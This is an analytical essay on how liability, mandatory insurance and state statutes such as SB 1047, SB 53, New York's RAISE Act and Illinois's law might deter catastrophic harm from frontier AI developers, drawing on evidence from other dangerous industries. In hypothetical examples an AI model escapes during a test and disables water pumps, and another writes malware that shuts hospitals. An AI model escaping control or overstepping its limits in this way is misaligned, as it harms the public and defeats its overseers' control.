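A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court could award. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can lose only what it owns, so its expected liability is $100 million, a tenth of the expected harm.

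In Shavell's model, a company chooses its spending on precautions, x, to make this total as small as possible:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as spending x rises, q is the chance that victims sue, h is the harm and y is the company's assets. The public would want the company to minimize x + p(x) × h instead. The company therefore spends too little if victims might not sue, or if the harm exceeds its assets.

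The developer in the example might have four precautions available, each adding to the one before.

| Precaution | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm avoided | Expected liability avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic tests and monitoring | $20 million | Falls from 1% to 0.6% | $400 million | $40 million |
| Stronger containment | $60 million | Falls from 0.6% to 0.4% | $200 million | $20 million |
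| Six-month delay for more tests | $150 million | Falls from 0.4% to 0.2% | $200 million | $20 million |
| Another year's delay | $300 million | Falls from 0.2% to 0.1% | $100 million | $10 million |

For the public, the first three are worth their cost, but the developer buys only the first. That leaves $600 million of expected harm, whereas buying all three would leave $200 million. If victims had only a 50% chance of tracing the disaster to the developer's model, even the basic tests would save the developer no more than they cost.

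All this assumes that managers know the true risk. If they believe the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000, they see an expected liability of $1 million and have no financial reason to buy any of the four. Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that overconfidence is common in a young industry full of startups, and that the race for market share and the hope of a government bailout can weaken incentives further. Managers also care about their reputations and about not killing people, so the formula probably understates how careful some developers would be, but a law has to work for the least careful developer too.

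However, limited assets also make precautions slightly cheaper, as the economist T. Randolph Beard pointed out, because a company that goes bankrupt would have lost the money it spent on them anyway. Trout notes that this effect matters little when disasters are unlikely. In the example, it would reduce the $20 million cost of basic tests by at most $200,000.

When damages could bankrupt a developer, Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability because a careful company can hope that a jury will excuse it. In one of his examples, a developer worth $5 billion faces a 2 percent chance of causing $200 billion in harm. It can cut that chance to 1 percent for $10 million, to 0.5 percent for $50 million, or to 0.1 percent for $200 million. The public would want the most expensive option. Under strict liability, the developer would choose the cheapest. Under negligence, it might choose the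 middle one if it expected a jury to accept that as reasonable care. But even if it does nothing, its expected liability is only $100 million, which is 2 percent of the $5 billion it could lose, so no rule about damages would give it a financial reason to spend $200 million.

He also warns that liability can make a company in trouble more reckless. If a developer worth $10 billion has already caused an accident and expects to owe $15 billion, its shareholders will get nothing unless it makes more than another $5 billion before the judgment. A dangerous release with a one-in-five chance of earning $10 billion then looks attractive to them, because they have nothing to lose if it goes wrong.

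### Richer developers and insured ones

A developer worth $50 billion would save five times as much from each precaution and would buy the first two. One worth $100 billion would buy the first three, which is what the public wants. Further wealth would make no difference, because the company could already pay for the whole disaster.

Alphabet, Google's parent, could probably survive a $100 billion judgment, so the same liability rule gives it a better incentive to prevent harm than it gives a startup. But market value is an unreliable guide to what a company could pay. Much of what investors pay for in an AI company is expected profit, which a disaster might destroy before any court reached a judgment. Almost no company could cover the damages from a $5 trillion disaster.

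Insurance can have much the same effect as wealth. Suppose a law requires the $10 billion developer to carry $40 billion of cover. At a 1 percent risk, a premium that only covered expected claims would be $400 million. The developer would not buy this policy voluntarily, because its expected liability without insurance is only $100 million. If the insurer can verify precautions, it would cut the premium by $160 million for basic tests and by $80 million for stronger containment. Together with the reduction in expected losses to its own assets, these discounts give the developer the same incentive as a company worth $50 billion, so it pays for both precautions.

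If the insurer charges the same premium whatever the developer does, the developer has no more incentive to take care than it had without insurance. It has even less incentive to prevent smaller harms that the policy covers in full, because it no longer pays for them, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers would also have to price a kind of disaster that has never happened. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, doubts that the market will solve these problems by itself. He suggests requiring insurance for catastrophic risks, with the mandate designed to encourage a single specialized insurer, ideally owned jointly by its policyholders. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns.

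### Why the two tools can work together

Shavell shows why it can be better to use both liability and regulation, which economists often treated as substitutes. In his numerical example, each company knows how much harm it would do in an accident, somewhere between $10,000 and $100,000, but the regulator knows only the range. A regulator acting alone has to set one standard for every company. Its best choice is to require $86.12 of precautions, the right amount for a company that would do the average harm of $55,000. This standard makes the least dangerous companies spend too much and lets the most dangerous spend too little.

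Liability corrects part of this, because companies that could do more harm could owe more in damages. The regulator can then set a lower standard, mainly for companies that liability would not deter. How much lower depends on what the companies own and how often victims sue.

| Assets and chance of suit | Better tool if used alone | Best standard with both | Companies the standard affects |
|---|---|---|---|
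| $80,000 and 90% | Liability | $70 | Those that would do less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 and 65% | Liability | $76 | Those that would do less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 and 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | All |

In the last row, liability is too weak to add anything, so the standard has to be as strict as if lawsuits did not exist, even though the most dangerous company there expects to pay 30 percent of the harm it might do. The $10 billion developer with an even chance of being sued expects to pay only 5 percent of a $100 billion disaster. On Shavell's reasoning, a statute aimed at such disasters should therefore be no weaker than it would be if people could not sue, although legislators who pass a modest safety statute often assume that tort law will make up the difference. Lawsuits would still be useful against the same developer for smaller harms, which Shavell's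 model leaves out because it gives each company only one kind of accident.

He also considers a regulator that knows about a danger the companies have misjudged. In the example with the richest companies, the best joint standard rises from $70 to $81 if the true harm is $10,000 more than they think. If the true harm is $10,000 less, the companies are already careful enough and the best standard is zero.

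Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion from a different problem, a company's possible uncertainty about what standard a court will apply. Suppose a $1 million precaution leaves a 10 percent chance of a $100 million accident, and a $4 million precaution leaves a 5 percent chance. Counting the expected harm, the $4 million precaution costs society $9 million, and the $1 million precaution costs it $11 million. A developer that knew juries would demand the $4 million precaution would buy it and owe no damages.

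Suppose the developer thinks a jury would find it negligent 30 percent of the time with the cheaper precaution and 20 percent of the time with the better one. Including expected damages, the cheaper precaution then costs it $4 million and the better one $5 million, so it chooses the cheaper one. A rule requiring the better precaution would correct this. If the developer feared harsh juries instead, it might spend too much on precautions, and a minimum standard would not prevent that.

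Kolstad and colleagues conclude that regulation can correct the errors that uncertainty causes under negligence, and that the regulatory standard should be lower than it would be without liability. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later completed the argument in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*. The argument fits frontier AI well, since no jury has yet said what reasonable care requires of a developer. But a statute reduces the uncertainty only if it is specific. A duty to take "reasonable" steps against catastrophe, as in the Senate draft, would leave developers with much the same uncertainty.

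Damages also cannot fully compensate someone who has died. According to *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, this can make combining liability with regulation better than negligence alone when potential victims can affect their own exposure to the risk. This condition fits people who take medical advice from a chatbot better than it fits bystanders in a pandemic.

### Weil's punitive damages

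Gabriel Weil accepts that a large enough disaster would bankrupt a developer, and tries to solve the problem mostly through liability. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, Weil (2024) would hold frontier developers strictly liable and require those with dangerous models to buy insurance. He would also let courts award punitive damages when a model causes a smaller harm that suggests a catastrophe was reasonably likely. The award would reflect the uninsurable part of the risk, so the developer would pay for a possible catastrophe while it still had money.

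For the incentive to be right, the award has to be

chance of catastrophe × loss nobody could pay ÷ chance of a smaller case

Suppose a model escapes during a test and disables a town's water pumps, causing $20 million in damage. Experts testify that, when the test began, there was a 1 in 100 chance of an incident like this and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $500 billion disaster. The developer and its insurer could have paid at most $50 billion for the disaster, leaving $450 billion unpaid. A 1 in 10,000 chance of $450 billion in unpaid harm is an expected unpaid harm of $45 million. Dividing that by the 1 in 100 chance of the smaller incident gives a punitive award of $4.5 billion, on top of the $20 million. Before the test, the developer would have faced a 1 percent chance of paying the $4.5 billion, an expected cost of $45 million.

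The award is only as accurate as the estimate of the catastrophe's probability. If the chance was 1 in 100,000, the award falls to $450 million. At 1 in 1,000 it rises to $45 billion, which would bankrupt most developers. Jurors have little experience with such probabilities and might treat all three as "very unlikely". Ordinary liability avoids this problem because a court only has to measure harm that has occurred. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, counts this among its advantages over a tax on risk. Weil's award loses that advantage because it requires the court to estimate risk, much as a tax authority would.

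Weil's award also faces legal obstacles. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. Nine times $20 million is $180 million, a small fraction of what the formula requires. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court barred juries from punishing a company for injuring people outside the case, and Weil's award would be based mostly on danger to such people. A legislature might do better with a civil penalty paid to the state.

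The proposal could also worsen the problem with testing that Ramakrishnan describes, because a developer's own risk estimate would become the plaintiff's best evidence for a larger award. It also relies on small incidents happening before a large one. An escaped agent may well cause several, but the first sign that a model has helped somebody make a pathogen could be the outbreak.

Weil praised SB 1047 in May 2024, while it was still moving through California's legislature, and called its safeguards valuable. But he objected to making a developer's liability depend on proof that it had violated the bill's requirements. The bill required a written safety plan that gave "reasonable assurance" against critical harm, and the Attorney General would have had to show that the plan fell short. Weil thought this would be extraordinarily difficult if nobody had thought of a better plan at the time.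 A developer that reasonably but wrongly decided its model was exempt would not have broken the law. He wanted developers to focus on making their models safe rather than on preventing an official from proving a violation.

He also disliked how the bill set its penalties. It capped them at 10 percent of the model's nonlabor training cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. If that cost was $100 million, the first penalty could not exceed $10 million, however dangerous the model was.

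His criticism is strong against a statute that makes an approved safety plan a complete defense. It has less force against a duty to run a particular test, because the Attorney General would only have to show that the developer had not run it.

### Outdated rules and unpayable damages

Rules also have weaknesses, mostly because regulators lack information. SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and others expected to perform comparably. Officials can measure computing power more easily than danger, but any such threshold will include some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Interest groups can also distort a standard, as Shavell acknowledges.

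A rule can outlast the problem it was written for. A legislature might require developers to put 500 fixed questions about hacking to every model, which would be a sensible test for a chatbot. A few years later, the main danger might be an agent that breaks into networks without being asked anything. The developer would still pass, and its staff would spend weeks on an obsolete test instead of devising a better one. A looser rule that required "appropriate" tests would stay relevant longer, but it would restore the uncertainty that Kolstad and colleagues hoped regulation would reduce.

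A regulator does not need to know more than a developer to require it to test its models and disclose the results. Shavell's model treats each side's knowledge as fixed, but a duty to test and disclose would add to what both know. The case for rules requiring testing and disclosure is therefore stronger than the case for rules that specify in detail how to build a safe AI model.

Liability gives developers too little incentive to prevent disasters whose damages exceed their assets. A developer worth $10 billion can pay no more for a $2 trillion disaster than for a $20 billion one, and if nobody survives to sue, it pays nothing. The same limit applies to a civil penalty imposed afterward. A statute does better only if officials enforce it before the disaster.

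## Evidence from other dangerous industries

Economic models can explain why lawsuits might fail to prevent a disaster, but not how often they fail. Other dangerous industries have had enough accidents for economists to try to measure that. Governments already regulated most of these industries, so almost nobody has been able to compare lawsuits alone with rules alone. Economists have mostly measured what changed when liability became stricter or companies had to buy insurance.

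### Small companies and toxic spills

In 1973 Allied Chemical stopped making the pesticide Kepone itself and hired Life Sciences Products, a small company that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Kepone dust soon covered the floor of the Life Sciences plant, and both companies illegally discharged the chemical into the James River in Virginia. Regulators fined Life Sciences $3.8 million. The company never paid because by then it was worth only $32, according to *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999).

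*Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) examined whether this was a wider pattern. It studied work that exposes people to substances that cause disease many years later. A large company that expects liability claims from such work can move it to a small company, which may have closed before anybody falls ill. The paper analyzed which industries small companies entered in the United States between 1967 and 1980, a period that includes changes to liability rules in the early 1970s. Many entered the industries with the highest potential liability.

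Small companies may have entered for other reasons, since stricter liability can change an industry's costs and prices in ways that might also attract newcomers able to pay their debts. Ringleb and Wiggins counted companies rather than illnesses, so their results cannot show that the work became more dangerous. The comparison with AI is also limited, because a company worth $32 could not train a frontier model. A developer could more easily shift risk after training, by licensing its model to a small company that runs dangerous agents. Victims might still sue the developer for supplying a defective component.

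Alberini and Austin studied whether strict liability makes chemical spills less harmful. Federal law imposed strict liability for cleaning up the worst toxic sites, and state laws covered many of the others. In 1987, 27 states imposed strict liability under these laws. By 1995, 40 did, and the rest relied on negligence. The two economists compared the number of people injured in spills across the states during those years.

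Alberini and Austin found that strict liability predicted about half as many injuries after they accounted for which states were likely to adopt it. In a direct comparison, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as similar states without it, but states with bad spill records were also more likely to adopt it. Alberini and Austin therefore estimated each state's likelihood of adopting strict liability from its past spills, industries and politics, and used that estimate in place of the law itself. When they looked only at states with strict liability, the improvement was slower, at about 10 percent over five years.

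The benefit seems to have come from larger companies. In states with strict liability, a 1 percent increase in the number of small plants was associated with a 1.24 percent increase in injuries, while the number of large plants made no clear difference. In negligence states, injuries rose with the number of large plants instead. The theory of judgment-proof companies predicts this pattern. In the published version of the study, Alberini and Austin (2002) add that small companies had not necessarily increased in number under strict liability, so the existing ones may have taken on riskier work.

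The main weakness is that the favorable result depends on the statistical correction. A state's past spills may predict its future injuries for reasons unrelated to its liability law, and the correction may not fully separate those reasons from the law's effect. The economists also had no data on companies' insurance or safety spending, and they used the number of employees at a plant as a rough measure of wealth. Their work somewhat supports Weil's preference for strict liability over negligence, but it has less bearing on whether AI also needs safety statutes, because they compared two forms of liability.

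### Insurance and leaking fuel tanks

Underground tanks at gas stations rust and can leak into drinking water. Federal rules issued in 1988 required owners to have at least $1 million of coverage for each leak, from an insurer or a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds that charged every owner the same small fee, regardless of their tanks' condition. Michigan's fund ran out of money, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance. One large insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old.

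Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states over 14 years. The economists gave the rates for Michigan and Illinois in a summary, Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?*

| State | Yearly leaks per 100 facilities before 1995 | After 1995 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, which switched to private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
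| Illinois, which kept its fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |

If Michigan's rate had fallen only as fast as Illinois's, it would have ended at about 3.5. Yin and colleagues estimate that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs, because owners replaced or closed their worst tanks.

Only one state switched, and it began with a higher leak rate, so it had more room to improve. Many tank records lacked dates, especially in Indiana, and the economists want others to repeat the study elsewhere. The study compared private insurance with a subsidized fund, so it did not measure whether insurance works better than lawsuits alone.

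The 46 percent fall in Illinois, where the fund ignored risk, also matters for the AI debate because it suggests that federal rules helped a great deal. The rules required leak detection on existing tanks by 1993 and protection against rust by 1998. Yin and colleagues expected leaks to decline everywhere as a result, but they did not set out to measure the rules' effect.

The rules also made it harder to hide a leak. Inspectors visited 30 to 40 percent of facilities in Michigan and Illinois each year, and an owner who failed to report a suspected leak risked a penalty of $11,000 a day. Insurers could set sensible prices because they knew which tanks leaked. An insurer covering a frontier developer has no similar record of which models cause disasters, and would need testing and incident reports to start building one.

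### Product liability alongside regulation

Shavell's 1983 model showed why a society might want both liability and regulation. His later paper with A. Mitchell Polinsky, *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), argues that product liability often isn't worth its cost for widely sold products such as cars and drugs. Companies already fear losing customers, and regulators already set safety standards, so lawsuits may add little safety. Lawsuits are also expensive, with the two sides together spending more than a dollar on legal costs for every dollar that reaches a victim.

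Polinsky and Shavell rely mainly on studies of three products.

| Product | Growth in liability | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft | Makers' liability and defense costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986 | Fatal accident rates kept falling, but more slowly than before |
| Cars | Liability expanded between 1950 and 1988 | No detectable effect on deaths |
| Diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus vaccine | Lawsuits rose from about 2 a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987 | Makers did not change the vaccine |

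John Graham, who studied the cars, also examined five safety problems, including the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto. He concluded that pressure from customers and regulators would eventually have led carmakers to fix all five without liability. But lawsuits may have sped up some of the fixes, partly by attracting publicity. The Raine suit may likewise have sped up OpenAI's introduction of parental controls.

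These studies could easily have missed a modest benefit, because many other influences on accident rates were changing at the same time. The vaccine result may reflect how long it takes to develop and license a new vaccine. The researchers also measured the effect of increasing liability, which is different from the effect of removing it.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) make a related objection in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. They call the evidence "surprisingly scant" and point out that Polinsky and Shavell's argument would remove even ordinary negligence claims against makers of widely sold products. An injured customer might then have fewer claims than in 1842, when English judges let only direct buyers sue a careless seller. They also think Polinsky and Shavell trust markets and regulators too much and ignore the principle that a wrongfully injured person should be able to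 hold the manufacturer accountable.

Goldberg and Zipursky are right that the evidence cannot justify abolishing negligence claims. Their appeal to principle is a good reason to let victims sue, but it does not show whether lawsuits prevent accidents. Polinsky and Shavell do not ask for immediate changes to the law, and they accept that the case for liability is stronger when a company injures strangers. A driver who distrusts a carmaker can buy another car, but the patient hurt in the hospital attack did not choose the AI model.

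The article is therefore weak support for shielding AI developers from lawsuits. It doesn't help Sacks and Bessent much either, since lawsuits added little in these industries partly because regulators were already doing much to improve safety. But regulation can also have little effect. Polinsky and Shavell cite the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who found no marked improvement in accident trends after the United States created its Consumer Product Safety Commission.

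### The Price-Anderson Act

Nuclear power is the closest of these comparisons to frontier AI, because one accident could cost far more than the company responsible could pay. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to attract private companies to the industry and guarantee some compensation for the public. For a large commercial reactor, the arrangement works as follows:

1. The operator needs a federal license. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets safety standards, inspects the plant and can order it to shut down.
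2. Claims from the public go, in effect, to the operator's insurance, even if a supplier caused the accident. After a serious release of radiation, the operator can lose the defense that it was careful, which makes its liability close to strict.
3. The operator must buy as much liability insurance as the private market offers. In 2024 this was $500 million for each site.
4. If the damage exceeds that amount, every operator in the country contributes, up to about $166 million per reactor. They pay in yearly installments after the accident, so the pool is a set of promises rather than a fund.
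5. These two layers, worth about $16 billion in 2024, are also the cap on liability. Congress has promised to consider further compensation but has not set money aside.

If an accident caused $40 billion of damage, the operator's insurer would pay the first $500 million and the second layer of coverage would supply roughly $15.5 billion. Victims would have to wait for Congress to decide what to do about the remaining $24 billion. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that the cap limits what the industry pays but not the harm.

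The pool gives each operator a financial reason to care about safety at its competitors' plants, but it has never had to pay a claim. The private insurers covered the claims from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which came to about $71 million. The nuclear record therefore shows that an industry can insure itself against a moderate accident, but not that the arrangement would work in a catastrophe. It also doesn't show how much safety came from insurance, because every operator was subject to federal licensing too.

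### Trout's version for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes applying much of this arrangement to frontier developers. Their liability would be strict, capped and exclusive, so victims could not also sue the developer's customers or suppliers. It would cover only "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Legislators might define these by the size of the loss, the type of failure, or whether the event involved weapons or critical infrastructure.

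Developers would have to insure against this liability. Trout argues that without a mandate, the fastest-growing developers may be those that most underestimate the danger. Premiums would make them pay for the risk now, even if they do not believe in it. The cap would be well above what a developer could pay by itself but low enough to keep premiums affordable. Trout suggests that a cap far above about $200 billion would mainly lead developers to do less rather than take more care.

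American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that provides liability cover for nuclear plants, sends engineers to inspect them. Another insurer, which the power companies jointly own, requires them to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that also inspects plants. When one company ignored repeated warnings, the institute shared them with the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. This is good evidence that private inspectors can have real power. But the institute could turn to a regulator, and Trout does not claim that insurance could fully replace regulation.

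A shared pool would be harder to build for AI because there are few frontier developers. If five of them had to raise $100 billion after a disaster, each would owe $20 billion, perhaps just as investors were abandoning the industry. Nuclear engineers also understand how a reactor can fail, and wind and distance limit where its radiation goes, while a pathogen or a copied model has no such limits. Trout would have a government scheme cover losses that nobody can insure, so the public would still bear the most extreme risks.

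Exclusive liability would simplify lawsuits and make the risk easier to insure, but it would also protect careless users of AI from victims' claims. If a company gave an AI agent access to a power grid without basic precautions, only the developer would owe victims damages.

### When insurers reduce risk

Insurance can also make accidents more likely through moral hazard. In the later *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout sets out when an insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh this effect. Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. Buying insurance makes it less careful, which raises the chance to 1.3 percent, but the insurer's inspections lower it by 0.5 percentage points, to 0.8 percent. Insurance has then reduced the risk overall. If the inspections had lowered it by only 0.2 points, the chance would be 1.1 percent, which is higher than without insurance.

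Insurers can reduce risk by leaving part of each loss with the customer, charging careful companies less, monitoring behavior, refusing cover or paying for safety research. Yet some have underpriced cover to win business, and others have encouraged customers to fill in checklists or to hide information that might be useful in a lawsuit. Whether insurance reduces risk depends on the customers, the kind of risk, the type of insurer and the level of competition.

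Trout thinks insurers could improve safety most for catastrophic accidents that injure people other than a company's customers, because market pressure does little to prevent them. Customers already put some pressure on companies to reduce small risks and product defects. This agrees with Polinsky and Shavell's distinction between customers and strangers.

Competition can weaken an insurer's efforts to improve safety. If one insurer pays for research into safer models, its rivals benefit without paying, and customers who dislike its safety advice can switch to another insurer. This is the main argument for the single specialized insurer that Trout proposes, since customers would have to buy cover and would have few alternatives. But a monopolist could overcharge them, so legislators might need to regulate its prices or let the developers own it jointly.

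Insurers may be least willing to cover the catastrophic risks that most need insurance. In 1983 at least a dozen American companies offered pollution insurance, and more than 40 had set up a pool to share the risk, according to *Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance*. By the end of 1984 only about eight insurers remained in the world. Most of those covered small businesses such as gas stations and dry cleaners, and just two would insure chemical plants and similar risks. If AI insurers retreated in the same way, a law requiring cover would in effect ban frontier development unless the government intervened.

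### Safety records and exposure to lawsuits

Kierans and colleagues draw on nuclear power, aviation software, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that detailed safety records can protect a careful developer in court. Ramakrishnan is less hopeful and warns that test results can become evidence against the company that produced them.

The nuclear industry provides the most direct support. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Decker and Rauhut, who consulted judges, lawyers and insurers and concluded that good records of how a company manages risk can significantly reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. But records are useful only if managers act on them. Before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japan's nuclear industry followed formal procedures while overlooking what other researchers call "uncomfortable knowledge".

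The aviation standard DO-178C requires developers to document software throughout its life so that regulators can trace each requirement to the finished code and its tests. This is a useful precedent for independent audits, but it suits software whose makers can specify what it should do. A frontier model may acquire abilities during training that nobody specified, and its developer would have no requirement to trace them back to.

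In healthcare, poor records can make it hard for an injured patient to prove whether the doctor or the AI system was at fault, even when the doctor reviewed the system's recommendation and made the final decision. Kierans and colleagues propose telling hospitals how a system performs for different groups of patients, and documenting how its developer built and tested it. Fault could be even harder to prove when a general-purpose agent works without supervision.

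Cybersecurity already has a system for reporting flaws that many companies share. Researchers list known software vulnerabilities in a common catalog, and often give the developer time to release a fix before they publish the details. The same approach could help with a flaw in a chatbot app. It would be less useful if a model had learned to help design a biological weapon, because the developer might have to retrain the model and could not recall copies already downloaded.

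Kierans and colleagues did not measure whether companies with better records lose fewer lawsuits or have fewer accidents. The comparison with AI is also weaker for two of their industries, nuclear power and aviation, because the law requires documentation in both. A nuclear operator cannot protect itself by keeping no safety records, because its regulator requires them. An AI developer may be able to avoid a damaging result by not running a test that no law requires. The nuclear and aviation cases are therefore better evidence for requiring records than for expecting developers to keep them voluntarily.

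The same difficulty affects their proposal to cap liability for developers that obtain a federal safety certificate. They present the Price-Anderson Act as proof that a cap can encourage companies to adopt strict standards voluntarily. But nuclear operators had to meet strict standards with or without a cap, because nobody may run a commercial reactor without a license. If certification were voluntary for AI, a developer with few assets would have little reason to apply, since bankruptcy already limits what it can lose.

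## What the statutes and bills require: testing, disclosure and shutdown

American companies do not need a license to train a frontier model, though they need one to run a commercial nuclear reactor. California's legislature came closest to setting binding safety standards for frontier developers when it passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. The laws that three states have adopted since then require much less. SB 1047 still merits close reading because it combined duties that negligence law already imposes with duties that only a statute can create.

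### SB 1047 as passed

The California Legislature's bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. A company that retrained somebody else's covered model also counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have revised the computing thresholds every year, but the $100 million floor would have stayed, so a new model that cost less to train would have been exempt however dangerous it was.

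The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either of two causes:

- a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for
- conduct by a model with little human supervision that would be a serious crime if a person did it

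A final clause added other harms of similar gravity. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, such as in a chemistry textbook.

The attack on the six hospitals would probably have qualified under the bill, because the model wrote the malware and shutting six hospitals could seriously damage public health. The bill did not limit "damage" to property, so the $700 million of lost business might have counted toward the threshold, although a court could have read the word more narrowly.

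Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, including by well-funded attackers, and be able to shut it down promptly. It also had to write a safety and security protocol, follow it, put senior staff in charge of it and publish a copy with sensitive details removed. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harm and how the tests accounted for changes others might make to the model. The protocol's requirements had to be objective and specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had met them.

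Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm, and keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests. It had to take reasonable care to add safeguards, and it could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

Every year after that, the developer had to hire an outside auditor and send the Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. It had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

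The bill let developers choose their own tests. This avoided the problem of an obsolete list of questions, but it also meant that an official who thought a developer's tests were too weak would have had to argue that the developer had not taken reasonable care.

### Old duties and new ones

The final version of the bill required reasonable care instead of the "reasonable assurance" that Weil had criticized, which moved it closer to ordinary tort law. The duties of reasonable care largely restated negligence law, and even the ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model had a rough precedent in *Lance v. Wyeth*.

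The California Legislature listed four considerations for judging whether a developer had been careful:

1. the quality of its protocol
2. how faithfully it followed the protocol
3. how the protocol compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models
4. how rigorously it investigated and managed the risks

None of these considerations was conclusive. The comparison with other developers plays much the same role as industry custom in *The T.J. Hooper*. The last consideration would have helped with Ramakrishnan's worry about testing, because a developer that avoided looking for dangers would have had a weaker defense.

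The new duties were those a developer could break without doing anything a tort court would consider negligent. No general rule of negligence requires a company to publish its safety plan, hire an auditor or tell an official about an accident that hurt nobody. A developer that skipped its biological weapons test would have violated SB 1047 on the day of release, even if no harm followed. However, the bill allowed a civil penalty only for a violation that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, so the state's main remedy against that developer would probably have been an injunction.

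One of the less noticed duties would have helped victims directly by requiring developers to take reasonable care to ensure that people could trace a model's actions, and any critical harm they caused, back to the model. In the hospital case, this clause would have given the developer a legal reason to keep the account logs that the patient needs to prove causation. It would have helped less with private copies of open models, because it required only what was reasonably possible.

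SB 1047 would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify customers using enough computing power to train a covered model, and to assess whether they intended to train one. Tort law has no obvious equivalent. A landlord, for example, is not normally negligent for failing to ask what machines a tenant is running.

### The veto

Newsom announced the veto on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. The Washington Examiner's *Newsom vetos ‘well-intentioned’ AI safety bill* (2024) quotes his other main objection, that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.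 He agreed with the bill's supporters that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he did not argue that lawsuits were enough.

The point about small models is sound. A model trained on biological data for $20 million might be more dangerous than a general chatbot that cost fifty times as much. But this is a reason to widen the bill. Newsom's concern about where a model is used makes good sense for software that screens job applicants or reads X-rays, but less for catastrophic harm, because a model that can help somebody make a pathogen is dangerous even in an ordinary chat window.

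SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, addresses neither objection. It uses the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and applies regardless of where customers use the model. Its findings state that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and might need more legislation. The main difference from the vetoed bill is that SB 53 requires far less of the developers it covers, so the cost of compliance and its effect on innovation probably mattered more to Newsom than the choice of threshold.

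### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) has been in effect since January 2026. New York's governor signed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on December 19, 2025, and an amendment to it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendment replaced that version with text close to California's.

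The governor of Illinois signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes it as substantially modeled on the other two. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois developers have until 2028 to comply with the rules on safety frameworks and audits.

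All three laws apply to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the framework and audits from 2028 |
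| What large developers must write | A safety framework, reviewed every year | The same, but "in detail" | The same as California |
| What they must test | Whatever their framework commits them to | The same | The same, with a yearly outside audit of compliance |
| What they must publish | The framework, and a report on each new model that summarizes its risk assessments | The same | The same, plus the audit report with sensitive parts removed |
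| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What else they must send the state | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | The same, plus a statement of who owns the company | The same as New York |

If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, all three laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours, and the developer must tell a suitable authority such as the police. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model.

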